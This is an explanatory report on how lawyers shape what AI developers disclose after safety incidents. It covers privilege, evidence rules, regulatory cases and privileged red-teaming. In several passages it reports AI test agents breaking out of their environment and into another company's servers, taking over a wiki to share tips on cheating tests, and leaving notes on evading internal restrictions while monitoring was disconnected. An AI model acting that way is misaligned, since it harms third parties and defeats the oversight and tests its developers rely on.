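# How legal counsel shapes what AI developers disclose after safety incidents

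## What do lawyers do after an AI safety incident?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm or nearly does, the company behind it has to decide what to investigate, what to write down, whom to tell, when to tell them, and how to word it. Lawyers advise on these decisions and sometimes run the whole response. They may be employees of the company (in-house counsel) or work at law firms it hires (outside counsel). Their advice affects how much regulators, researchers and the public learn about AI failures.

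A safety incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or acted outside the limits its developer had set. The developer is the company that trains and tests the system. Incidents fall into three main types:

- An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, acts outside its test environment. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
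- A chatbot harms a user, for instance by giving dangerous advice that the user follows.
- A machine under AI control has a physical accident, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian.

Outsiders have seen very little of how lawyers work inside AI companies. Researchers know far more about how lawyers respond to data breaches, and a developer's lawyers have good reason to follow the same routine when an AI agent breaks into another company's servers, since that is a cyberattack. The routine fits the other two types of incident less closely, because the developer may first learn of the event from a complaint or a police report.

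### The rules behind the advice

In the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side must give the other material that is relevant, non-privileged and proportional to the needs of the case. *AI Tools, Legal Advice and the Limits of Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026), a note by the law firm Williams Mullen, applies this standard to employees' conversations with AI chatbots. An engineer's hasty message on the night of an incident can therefore be shown to a jury years later.

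Attorney-client privilege is the best-known exception. It lets a company withhold confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice or a lawyer gives it. It does not cover the underlying facts (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, 2023). If an engineer emails a lawyer that the team ignored an alarm, the company can withhold the email, but the other side can still ask the engineer under oath whether the alarm went off. The privilege can extend to outside specialists whose help the lawyer needs to give advice, which explains much of how companies hire investigators.

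Work-product protection covers material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect litigation. An opponent can still obtain the material if they have a substantial need for it and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship.

A company can lose, or waive, either protection, usually by sharing the material or relying on it. According to a law note on Mondaq, a legal news site, showing a privileged memo to an outsider may be enough to waive attorney-client privilege, while work-product protection normally lasts until the material reaches an adversary. *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response*, a guide by the law firm Shumaker for companies under attack, warns that disclosing one report can waive protection over related material too. Being open with one audience can therefore hurt the company in court. Schwarcz and colleagues found that data-breach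 lawyers frequently refuse to share written documents with insurers, regulators and law enforcement because they fear waiver.

### The first weeks

Engineers normally handle detection. An alert goes off or an outsider complains, and the staff on duty judge how serious the event is. Many events go no further. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, an alert on 27 June 2026 led its responders to agents misusing an internal tool, and the on-call staff advised that the test could keep running. The break-in at Hugging Face came two weeks later. Dates like these matter to lawyers because legal notification deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident, so somebody has to say when that was.

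Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2022) reported in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* that after a suspected breach, companies increasingly call a lawyer before they call a security firm, a public relations agency or their insurer. Lawyers coordinated the response to more than 4,000 cyber incidents in 2018 and directed about half of the security firm CrowdStrike's investigations in 2020. They instruct the company's staff, hire specialists, manage public messaging and deal with insurers and regulators. Companies put lawyers in charge mainly to keep the response confidential, though some lawyers also claim to be good at coordinating several tasks at once. Some security professionals dispute this and say that routing everything through a lawyer causes delay. OpenAI's technical report lists outside counsel among the "key partners"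 in the company's own response.

Once a lawsuit or an official investigation looks likely, counsel issues a litigation hold, an instruction to keep every record that may be relevant. In notes on AI records, the law firms K&L Gates (*Litigation Minute*, 2026) and KJK (2026) both tell companies to find out which AI tools their employees have been using. KJK adds that free accounts often keep material for a shorter time than paid ones. AI developers have a further problem because the AI system itself writes much of the record. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face break-in worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

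A legal hold requires a company to keep existing records but not to create new ones, so counsel can order staff to preserve everything and, in the same week, ask to hear the most sensitive findings orally. Shumaker's guide recommends roughly this approach, advising companies to preserve relevant materials, write with restraint, and prefer oral briefings for the most sensitive legal analysis.

Lawyers choose investigators according to the rules on privilege. Shumaker advises having outside counsel hire the forensic firm under a contract for that one incident, and paying the fee from the legal budget where possible. A separate team restores the systems and handles notices to regulators. The retailer Target ran two investigations this way after hackers stole 41 million payment card numbers in 2013, and a court later protected the one that served its lawyers. The method can fail because courts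 look at an investigation's actual purpose. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a breach report by the security firm Mandiant, even though a law firm had directed Mandiant's work.

A developer may also invite outsiders who intend to publish. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on its premises. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. The engagement did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process, so the researchers' report does not show what OpenAI's lawyers did.

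Counsel must then work out who has to be told about the incident. A company can disclose it publicly or report it confidentially to a regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). No US law required OpenAI to disclose the incidents its agents caused in 2026, so in the US the decision was largely the company's own. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who at the company decides on notifying affected parties. Its plan mentions security and safety staff and "other response functions", but not lawyers.

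Virtually every lawyer whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed said that, if there is a final report at all, lawyers and investigators write it together, and the lawyers ask for changes to language that a plaintiff could take out of context. One lawyer's guidelines included "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Some of these changes are ordinary good editing, and a plain factual account serves every reader. But whether a server was vulnerable is a fact, and leaving it out may deprive an injured party of the information they most need.

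The company often publishes its first statement before the investigation is over. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, a day after making the connection, and called its findings preliminary. It added to the announcement on 28 and 29 July. The first addition explained that the "pre-release model" mentioned in the original text was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. The technical report followed on 26 August and disclosed that the company had missed several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounted that day. First statements nearly always need correcting, so calling the findings preliminary is honest and also gives the company some protection when it corrects them.

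### Timing, content, wording and audience

Counsel can change when outsiders learn about an incident, which facts they get, how the company describes those facts, and who receives them. A company can be open in some of these respects and guarded in others. It may tell a regulator everything within days but tell the public nothing for months, or publish quickly but leave out the most awkward fact.

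All four were in dispute in September 2026, after Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a largely dormant German programming wiki and used it to swap tips on cheating in tests. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the incident, which it did only after that first story. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks. Nolan notes that the company did not say what it had known or when it had found out.

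According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI treated the wiki episode as "misalignment", the field's term for an AI system failing to follow human intentions, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face break-in under a traditional security-incident playbook. The wording had practical consequences because companies have established practices for whom to call and notify after a security incident, but OpenAI argued that the industry had no disclosure standard for misalignment.

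Disclosure also varied by audience. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. Representative Pat Ryan said that OpenAI had refused to answer questions from Ryan and fellow Representative Greg Casar about cases similar to the Hugging Face incident. Eleven days after its confirmation, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing such events, along with reports on six further incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

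### Telling legal motives from others

None of this proves that lawyers made the choices. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the wiki, and OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. Outsiders cannot settle the question by reading the legal advice, because the privilege that shields an investigation also keeps that advice confidential.

A company's silence is hard to interpret even when its dates are known, because there can be several reasons for it. Security staff want to keep a software flaw secret until the vendor has repaired it. Commercial staff want to protect trade secrets. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning for intellectual property reasons. Communications staff fear bad headlines. And a company may say little in the first days because it knows little. In each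 of these cases, a lawyer worried about a lawsuit would have recommended the same restraint. Legal advice can also push toward disclosure. A lawyer who finds a 15-day reporting deadline in a statute will tell the client to report, even if the communications staff would rather not.

Court rulings are the most dependable way to learn how lawyers run investigations after an incident. When a company claims privilege and its opponent objects, the judge has to examine how the investigation worked. The Capital One ruling put on record who hired Mandiant, who directed it and who inside the bank received its report. But such rulings come only from cases in which somebody sued and then fought over documents.

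Interviews can cover cases that never get to court. Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others. They caution that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They also studied cyberattacks and did not interview in-house counsel, so applying their findings to AI developers requires inference.

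Inquiry reports can establish what happened and when, so readers can check the company's own account against them. How useful they are for this depends heavily on who set the inquiry's terms. Wijk and colleagues say they worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Leaks come from people the company did not choose, sometimes within weeks of the event, but these witnesses are anonymous, each may have seen only part of what happened, and the company can deny what they say.

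The last method is to compare a company's successive statements, which requires no inside source. On 29 July OpenAI described CrowdStrike as an external adviser helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done. The introduction to the August report describes a similar role and adds that CrowdStrike helped identify improvements to technology and procedures. Later, the report lists CrowdStrike among experts "retained to assist counsel". The difference would matter in court, where protection from disclosure depends on whether the work served legal or business purposes. A lawyer may have chosen the later phrase to support a privilege claim, but it may also simply describe the contract, and CrowdStrike may have done both kinds of work.

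## How can a public statement be used against the company that makes it?

A plaintiff, a regulator and a shareholder can each base a different claim on the same sentence in a company's announcement, so counsel edits it with all three in mind. Counsel also has to weigh these risks against the legal risks of staying silent and being found out.

### The company's own words as evidence

US courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. But Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a company's opponent offer statements that the company made, adopted or authorised. The opponent may also offer what an employee said about matters within their job while they worked there. A company blog post plainly qualifies, and an engineer's social media post about a system they work on may qualify even if nobody approved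 it.

In many older cases, an employee's statement could be used against the company only if the employee had authority to speak for it. *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions*, a chapter of an evidence treatise, gives the example of a truck driver who apologises after a crash for having been drinking. The victim could not use the apology against the trucking company under those cases but can under the present rule, so counsel has a good reason to tell staff not to discuss an incident.

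A company's statement can be used against it even if the statement was not against the company's interest when made. In 2011 the rule-makers dropped the word "admissions" from the rule's heading because, as the chapter *§ 32.05 Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents* records, the rule covers such statements too. A reassuring sentence, such as "we monitor every test", can do the most damage if the monitoring turns out to have lapsed.

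Only the opponent can use the exemption, so a company cannot rely on it to offer its own press release as proof that it behaved well. Rule 106 partly offsets this by letting the company insist, if the plaintiff reads out one sentence, that the jury also hear whatever else fairness requires. A caveat is therefore most useful in the same document as the claim it qualifies.

The employee rule doesn't cover what former employees say after leaving, but an amendment makes those statements more useful to plaintiffs. Before the amendment, an earlier statement that contradicted a witness's testimony counted as proof only if the witness had made it under oath at a formal proceeding, according to a rules committee report from the U.S. Courts. Otherwise, the jury could use it only to judge whether the witness was believable. The amendment, which Chief Justice Roberts (2026) sent to Congress with an effective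 date of 1 December 2026, removes the oath requirement.

AI incidents also produce transcripts from the agents themselves. The ban on hearsay probably does not cover these, because Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion. The plaintiff would still have to show that the transcripts are genuine and relevant.

Settlement talks get more protection than public statements. When two sides negotiate over a disputed claim, Rule 408 bars each from using what the other says to prove that the claim is valid or how much it is worth. A developer can therefore be franker with an injured company's lawyers than with the public.

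### Proof of what the company knew

A public statement also helps establish what a company knew and when. To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff generally has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm. A developer that has published an account of one agent's escape will struggle to argue that the next escape was unforeseeable. The account may therefore hurt the developer more in a lawsuit over a later incident than in one over the incident it describes.

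Knowledge can also create a duty to warn. Many US states require manufacturers to warn customers about some dangers discovered after a sale, though the states disagree about how far the duty goes. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, the duty applies if a reasonable seller would have given the warning. Courts applying that test ask whether the seller knew or should have known of a substantial risk, whether it could identify and reach people who did not know, whether they could act on the warning, and whether the danger justified the effort. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers would struggle to argue that it cannot reach its users, since it can put a notice on their screens. Lawyers still dispute whether a chatbot is a "product", but if the duty applies, counsel should recommend disclosure, because an adequate warning would meet it.

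A public statement about a danger can help a plaintiff seek punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation in order to punish. These damages usually require something worse than carelessness, such as conscious disregard of a known danger. The plaintiff can use a dated statement to show that the company knew of the danger by that date, then ask what it did in response.

Officials can quickly use a company's words against it, as they did with OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. On 3 August 2026, 13 days after the announcement, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Quoting OpenAI's own statement, they demanded that it stop evaluations that prompt its models to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". They also argued that OpenAI had been "on notice"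 of the risk, but their evidence for this came from Reuters' reporting from insiders, so a more guarded announcement would not have kept it from them. Reuters had described an agent's notes on evading internal restrictions and earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected.

### Which repairs Rule 407 protects

A company that fixes a problem after an accident may seem to admit that the problem existed. Rule 407 bars plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning, if the measure would have made the earlier harm less likely. For example, if an agent escapes during a test and the developer then adds monitoring, the victim cannot offer the new monitoring as proof that the test was negligent.

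The protection has exceptions. The plaintiff can use the repair to contradict a witness. If the company disputes that it controlled the system or that a safer method was feasible, the plaintiff can also use the repair to show that. For example, if a manager testifies that no better monitoring was possible, the plaintiff can tell the jury about the monitoring the company installed a week later.

The rule also does not usually cover the investigation that led to the repair. In *Rigsbee v. City & County of Honolulu* (2019), a case about a firefighter's death after a training accident on a rescue watercraft, the city wanted to exclude the fire department's own report. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii excluded only the four pages of recommendations and admitted the rest, including the timeline, the findings and the contributing factors. By the same reasoning, a court may exclude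 a developer's list of planned fixes but admit its explanation of what went wrong. Counsel therefore has a reason to keep the explanation short and to put the recommendations in a separate section.

According to the rule-makers' notes, reprinted in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), Rule 407 applies only to measures taken after the event that caused the injury in the lawsuit. Suppose an agent breaks into company A in March, the developer tightens its controls in April, and another agent breaks into company B in June. The rule stops company A from using the April change to prove negligence, but it does not stop company B, because the change came before B's break-in.

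Federal courts disagree about whether Rule 407 requires a repair to be connected to the plaintiff's injury. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) contrasts two medical-device cases. Denise Chlopek lost most of a toe after using a cooling device continuously, and the manufacturer later added a warning against such use. A federal appeals court excluded the new label and held that the manufacturer's motive for changing it was irrelevant. In a case about hernia mesh, an Ohio district judge required a causal link between the injury and the later measure, since otherwise a change made ten years afterwards could qualify. McQuillan prefers the Ohio reading. The choice would matter a great deal to AI developers, which update their models often, because the appeals court's broader reading could extend Rule 407 to any routine update that happened to reduce the risk.

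State rules can be harsher. In Texas, a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser that a product is defective is admissible to prove the defect, according to Texas Evidence's *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence*. A company there may have to send its customers a warning letter that they can later show to a jury. Rule 407 also governs only what a party may prove in court, so a regulator can still read about the repair and ask why the company needed it.

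### Misleading the public

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general enforce similar bans in state consumer laws. A company can break these laws by misdescribing an incident, even one it had no specific duty to report.

FTC staff went further in a blog post on data breaches, writing that a company may violate Section 5 if it withholds information people need to protect themselves from foreseeable harm, whether or not a breach-notification law applies. One of their examples was Uber, which hid a breach from consumers for more than a year. The FTC had alleged that this silence helped make Uber's promise of reasonable security deceptive. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Blog* (2022) objected that this supposed duty doesn't define a breach or explain how to judge the risk. The criticism is fair, and the uncertainty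 would be even greater for a misbehaving AI agent, because the staff were writing about stolen personal data.

Two US regulators used a false statement by Blackbaud, which supplies software to charities, in cases against the company. A hacker got into Blackbaud's systems in early 2020 and went unnoticed for three months. Blackbaud then waited nearly two months to tell its customers. In a July notice quoted by The Record, it assured them that "no personal information about your constituents was accessed". About two weeks later it learned that this was wrong, but it did not tell customers the full scope until October. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the delay left people unable to guard against identity theft. It also alleged that the July notice was deceptive and relied on the notice in a claim of unfairness, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The Securities and Exchange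 Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, alleged that the same notice had misled investors. Blackbaud settled with both agencies.

The sanctions can be mild. Illuminate Education, a school software company, took nearly two years to tell some school districts about a breach, according to the FTC. The proposed order against it included no financial penalty, which a law note on Mondaq criticized. But once an FTC order is final, each violation of it can bring a civil penalty.

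### Half-truths to investors

Investors can sue a company over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, but they have a much weaker claim if the company says nothing. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* that a pure omission does not violate the part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule that deals with misleading statements. The rule also covers sales of private shares, so a developer can be sued under it even if it isn't publicly traded.

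In the leading example, Google staff discovered in March 2018 that a bug in the Google+ social network had exposed private data to outside app developers for three years. Google's legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosure would probably trigger "immediate regulatory interest" and almost guarantee that chief executive Sundar Pichai would have to testify before Congress. Rhode Island, which led the investors' lawsuit, alleged that executives read the memo and chose to say nothing. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story that October.

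Judge Ikuta's opinion for a federal appeals court in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021) let the claims over the two quarterly reports go ahead but rejected claims over ten other statements. At that stage the court had to rely on the investors' plausible allegations, so the ruling does not establish that executives meant to deceive anyone or that lawyers recommended silence. The executives allegedly made the decision after staff described the drawbacks of disclosure.

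Alphabet later settled with investors for $350 million, which a judge approved in September 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet $350 Million Investor Accord, Legal Fees Approved* (2024). A separate suit by Google+ users over the exposure itself ended in a $7.5 million settlement, CPO Magazine reports. The two groups had different losses, and investors can point to a fall in the share price, so the gap between the settlements can't simply be attributed to concealment. The $350 million settlement was also exceptionally large. ISS Governance, which tracks such cases, puts the previous largest privacy and cybersecurity settlements with shareholders at $149 million for Equifax and $80 million for Yahoo, and notes that these lawsuits have had mixed success.

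### The risks of staying silent

Concealing an incident can leave a company open to a lawsuit for longer, because courts may pause the time limit for suing while a defendant hides the facts a victim would need to bring a case.

Silence alone is not usually obstruction of justice, but employees risk committing it if they destroy or falsify records or mislead an official inquiry to protect that silence. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing an FTC investigation after he hid a new breach from the agency while it was examining an earlier one. The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI told it to preserve documents on 11 subjects and warned of court sanctions if it did not. After that warning, deleting an embarrassing file could have harmed OpenAI more than disclosing it.

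### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer's lawyers estimate that a full public account of an incident would add $20 million in expected liability. Saying nothing would cost the company $150 million if outsiders find out about the incident, and nothing if they don't.

If *p* is the chance that outsiders find out, the expected cost of silence is *p* × $150 million. Disclosure costs $20 million, so silence looks cheaper only when *p* is below 20/150, or about 13%.

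A third option is to make a statement that is true but incomplete. If this costs $5 million immediately and another $60 million should the missing facts come out, the expected cost is $5 million + *p* × $60 million. The last column of the table is calculated on the assumption that the partial statement attracts attention and so doubles the chance that outsiders find the missing facts.

| Chance that outsiders find out if the company is silent | Silence | Full disclosure | Partial statement | Partial statement that doubles the chance |
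|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $7.5m | $20m | $8m | $11m |
| 10% | $15m | $20m | $11m | $17m |
| 15% | $22.5m | $20m | $14m | $23m |
| 25% | $37.5m | $20m | $20m | $35m |
| 50% | $75m | $20m | $35m | $65m |

If the partial statement does not change the chance, it is the cheapest option when *p* is between about 6% and 25%, but if it doubles the chance, it is never the cheapest. A lawyer who recommends a partial statement is therefore counting on it to satisfy people's curiosity, which it may not do. Less than two weeks after OpenAI's first announcement, the attorneys general told it to preserve records of any earlier intrusion by its agents.

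The chance that an incident becomes public also grows over time. If the chance is 5% each year, the total reaches about 14% after three years and 23% after five. It starts out much higher when the incident has an outside victim than when the failure never leaves the developer's own servers. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI knew that its own agent was responsible, so OpenAI could not realistically have kept that incident secret.

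Weak penalties push the other way. If concealment would cost only $60 million, silence looks cheaper until the chance of exposure reaches 33%.

The largest omission from this calculation is harm to other people. If silence leaves users exposed to a danger they could have avoided, their losses count only to the extent that they sue and win. The calculation also treats the company as one decision-maker, although the executive who chooses silence may have left before the company has to pay. The $20 million may be too high if candour makes plaintiffs and regulators more lenient.

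The table also leaves out lawyers' duties. If a statute requires a report, the company cannot lawfully stay silent, even if silence looks advantageous. The professional rules in most US states prohibit lawyers from helping a client commit fraud, and allow them to reveal a client's confidences to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. Those rules do not require a lawyer to publicize an embarrassing incident that the client has no legal duty to disclose.

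### Why incident statements sound the way they do

These risks explain much of the cautious language in incident statements. Companies can also use each of the usual phrases honestly, so the wording alone cannot show that a company is hiding something.

OpenAI called its July findings preliminary, and they changed when its review later established that its agent had accessed four accounts on four outside services. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned its clients that more could emerge. If an opponent quotes the findings in court, OpenAI can ask for the jury to also hear that it called them preliminary. But calling a statement preliminary is a poor excuse for leaving a known error uncorrected. If Blackbaud had called its July notice preliminary, customers would still have needed the correction in August.

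"No evidence of" is the right phrase when investigators have searched properly and found nothing. It claims less than "did not happen", so it is harder to prove false. But it is also true when nobody has looked or when the records no longer exist. Google's logs covered only the latest two weeks of a bug that had lasted three years. A company in that position could truthfully report no evidence of misuse while telling its users almost nothing. Readers also need to know what the investigators searched and how far back the records went.

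Passive verbs are useful when investigators know what happened but not who did it. Reuters reported that monitoring systems at OpenAI "had been disconnected", which leaves open whether a person or an agent disconnected them, and its sources may not have known. If the company does know, the passive hides what a plaintiff most wants to find out. "An employee switched off the monitor" describes an act the company may be held responsible for, while "monitoring was interrupted" could describe a power cut.

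AI developers can also make the model the subject of the sentence. OpenAI wrote that its models had "identified and used publicly exposed credentials", while the attorneys general wrote that OpenAI had "unleashed" an experimental model. OpenAI's sentence is more precise about the event, but it leaves out the people who designed the test and decided how closely to watch it.

A narrow denial can give customers the information they need. OpenAI's agent used computing infrastructure run by Modal Labs as a staging point on its way to Hugging Face. Modal's technology chief said that the platform and its isolation systems had not been breached and that the weakness was in one customer's configuration. Other customers could infer that they should check their own settings but did not need to leave the platform. The denial also shifts responsibility away from Modal. It would become a half-truth only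 if Modal had left out something that changed its meaning, such as repeated warnings that customers were making the same mistake. There is no public sign that it did.

Stock reassurances are harder to justify, because they tell customers nothing about the incident and give a regulator a promise to compare with the company's conduct. National Law Review's *When “We Take Security Seriously” Isn’t Enough* (2026), a commentary on the Illuminate case, warns that such phrases become liabilities when a company's practices do not match them.

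## When can an incident investigation be kept out of court?

A plaintiff who has read a company's public statement will want the investigation behind it, which may identify the engineers involved, the alerts they missed and the repairs nobody made. The company can withhold the investigation only if attorney-client privilege or work-product protection applies. In US courts, that depends mainly on why the company commissioned the investigation, and a lawyer's involvement is no longer enough to protect it.

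### Two tests of purpose

Most incident investigations are meant both to help engineers repair the system and to help lawyers advise on lawsuits and reporting duties.

Most courts decide whether attorney-client privilege applies by looking at the communication's dominant purpose, as Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke explain in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*. A company can withhold a communication if it mainly wanted legal advice, but not if it mainly wanted help with its business, even if a lawyer attended every meeting.

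Work-product protection depends instead on a document's connection to litigation. In *In re FirstEnergy Corporation* (2025), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, applied the protection to documents created "because of" a reasonable expectation of litigation rather than for ordinary business purposes. Judges in data-breach cases often ask whether the company would have commissioned much the same report if nobody had been likely to sue. If so, the threat of a lawsuit did not cause the report, and the protection does not apply.

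A company that takes safety seriously can find it hard to keep an incident report out of court, because it needs to investigate whether or not anyone sues. If an agent escapes from a test, for example, the developer has to find out how. To protect the report, the developer's lawyers have to show that it differs from the one the engineers would have needed anyway.

### What judges decided after data breaches

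Courts used to give more weight to the lawyers' role, according to *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), a review of the main cases by the law firm Debevoise. In 2017 a California federal court protected a report on a breach at the credit bureau Experian because the investigators had first delivered it to outside counsel, on counsel's instructions.

In 2015, a Minnesota court had a stronger reason to protect the investigation by Target's lawyers from disclosure, because Target had run two investigations. One team was already looking into the breach in the ordinary course of business, so Target could plausibly say that the lawyers' investigation had a different purpose.

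The health insurer Premera failed to keep Mandiant's investigation of its data breach out of court. Mandiant was already working for Premera when outside counsel arrived, and its scope of work stayed the same. An Oregon federal court found in 2017 that the only changes were that Mandiant now reported to the lawyers and labelled its communications "privileged". Capital One lost in 2020 for similar reasons. Mandiant's earlier work for the bank resembled its work on the breach, and the bank paid for the breach work from a fund for "business critical" expenses.

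Good security practice is to hire investigators before an incident, so that they know the company's systems and can install sensors in advance, but the earlier contract weakens the claim to legal protection. Debevoise calls this a Catch-22. A separate contract for the incident can help, but AI developers may find it harder than banks do to separate the investigation from routine work. The people best able to explain why a model misbehaved are often those who trained it, and investigating misbehaviour is already part of their job.

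A second investigation must also have actually taken place. Clark Hill, a law firm that suffered a cyberattack, told a court in Washington, D.C. that it had run two investigations. In 2021 the judge found that the investigators hired by counsel had done most of the work, and saw no evidence that the firm said to have run the other investigation had worked on the incident. The judge concluded that Clark Hill had wanted the investigators' cybersecurity expertise, not legal advice.

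Two other companies, the convenience-store chain Rutter's and the pub and hotel company McMenamins, lost on related grounds. In 2021 a Pennsylvania court held that litigation could not have been the "primary motivating factor" behind a report prepared for Rutter's. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* cites the 2023 ruling against McMenamins in advising companies to state in the contract how the work relates to legal advice or expected litigation. It also advises them to consult outside counsel before using the report for anything else.

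Judges can also protect some documents from an investigation and not others. In a 2024 case against Samsung, a New Jersey court ordered the company to hand over slides updating it on the investigation and a report of technical findings, but protected a memo containing counsel's own thinking. The court also treated the report's wide circulation inside Samsung as a reason not to protect it. In 2025 a Florida court refused to protect reports that the mortgage company Lakeview had prepared mainly to comply with regulation. By the same reasoning, a report that a developer writes mainly because an AI law requires it would not be privileged.

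Under these rulings, a company has a stronger claim to keep a report out of court if it follows the hiring and payment arrangements that Shumaker recommends, shows the report to few people, and keeps technical findings separate from legal analysis. Each factor is reasonable evidence of the report's purpose, but none is conclusive. For instance, OpenAI described CrowdStrike as retained to assist counsel, but under the Premera ruling that would not be enough if CrowdStrike would have done the same work anyway.

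The same factors give a company reasons to keep its fullest account of a failure from the engineers who have to prevent the next one. The company can write a separate technical report for them, as Shumaker recommends. But a plaintiff can probably obtain that report, so counsel has a reason to limit its detail. Schwarcz and colleagues' interviews also suggest this effect.

### The FirstEnergy ruling

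The Sixth Circuit took a more generous view of privilege in October 2025, in a case about bribery. In July 2020 federal prosecutors charged the Ohio politician Larry Householder over an alleged scheme in which the utility FirstEnergy contributed millions of dollars to his campaign funds and he backed a $1.3 billion bailout. FirstEnergy's share price fell 45% the day after the charges became public. Within a week the company and a committee of its board had each hired a different law firm to investigate. Shareholders then sued and asked for everything the two investigations had produced. A district judge ordered FirstEnergy to hand it over, reasoning that the company had used the results to make business decisions.

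The appeals court overturned the order. It held that attorney-client privilege depends on whether a company seeks legal advice, not on what it later does with that advice. Nearly all companies facing serious criminal and civil claims would also have business reasons for consulting lawyers. On work product, the shareholders had already conceded that FirstEnergy would not have investigated without the Justice Department's case. The full court refused to rehear the case that November, according to Law360's *In re: FirstEnergy Corporation*.

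The decision conflicts less than it seems to with the data-breach rulings, in which judges treated business use and wide circulation as signs of a business purpose. A judge can still consider how a company used and shared a report as evidence of why it wanted the report. The Sixth Circuit objected to treating later business use as decisive when the other evidence pointed to legal advice.

The FirstEnergy investigation also differed in kind, because lawyers themselves investigated whether people had broken the law. After a data breach like Capital One's, technical specialists work out how an intruder got in, which a company needs to know to keep operating safely. FirstEnergy is the closer precedent if a developer's lawyers are investigating whether a manager lied to a regulator about an agent's escape, but Capital One is probably closer if the question is why the monitoring failed.

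### Red-teaming under privilege

Some lawyers recommend using privilege before anything has gone wrong. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Good testers record their prompts, the failures they find and the repairs they suggest. A plaintiff could use those records to show that the developer knew about a flaw and did too little. Eichen and colleagues, who wrote their guide while working at an AI law firm, warn that this risk gives companies a reason not to write the results down.

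One proposal is for AI developers to copy Target by splitting the work between two teams. One team would test the model's general performance. The other, under outside counsel, would look for output that could create legal liability, such as copied text or biased hiring decisions. Counsel would hire a different vendor from the one that does the business testing, under a contract that defines the work as helping counsel give legal advice. The reports from this work would link each finding to a legal consequence and go only to employees who deal with the legal risk.

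No court had ruled on the idea when Eichen and colleagues wrote. They thought privilege would probably apply to testing for compliance with particular laws, but would be harder to claim for general testing. Much of the testing relevant to the agent incidents of 2026 would count as general, because whether an agent can break out of its test environment is mainly an engineering question, even though a break-out might also violate computer-crime law. If a developer's only escape tests were the privileged ones, a judge could reasonably conclude, as in Clark Hill, that the lawyers were supervising ordinary safety work.

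Eichen and colleagues also say the safest course is to give regulators and the public nothing based on privileged red-teaming, or to keep any disclosure minimal and high-level. AI developers often publish test results when they release a model. A developer following this advice would publish only the business team's results, and readers could not tell whether the lawyers' team had found something worse. Outsiders do not know how many developers work this way.

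### OpenAI's internal messages

Authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement over training models on their work, and the case required a judge to apply these rules to an AI developer's everyday records. On 1 October 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected most of the disputed privilege claims and ordered OpenAI to produce the messages they covered. Although the case is not about a safety incident, engineers responding to one would use the same chat channels and copy in the same lawyers.

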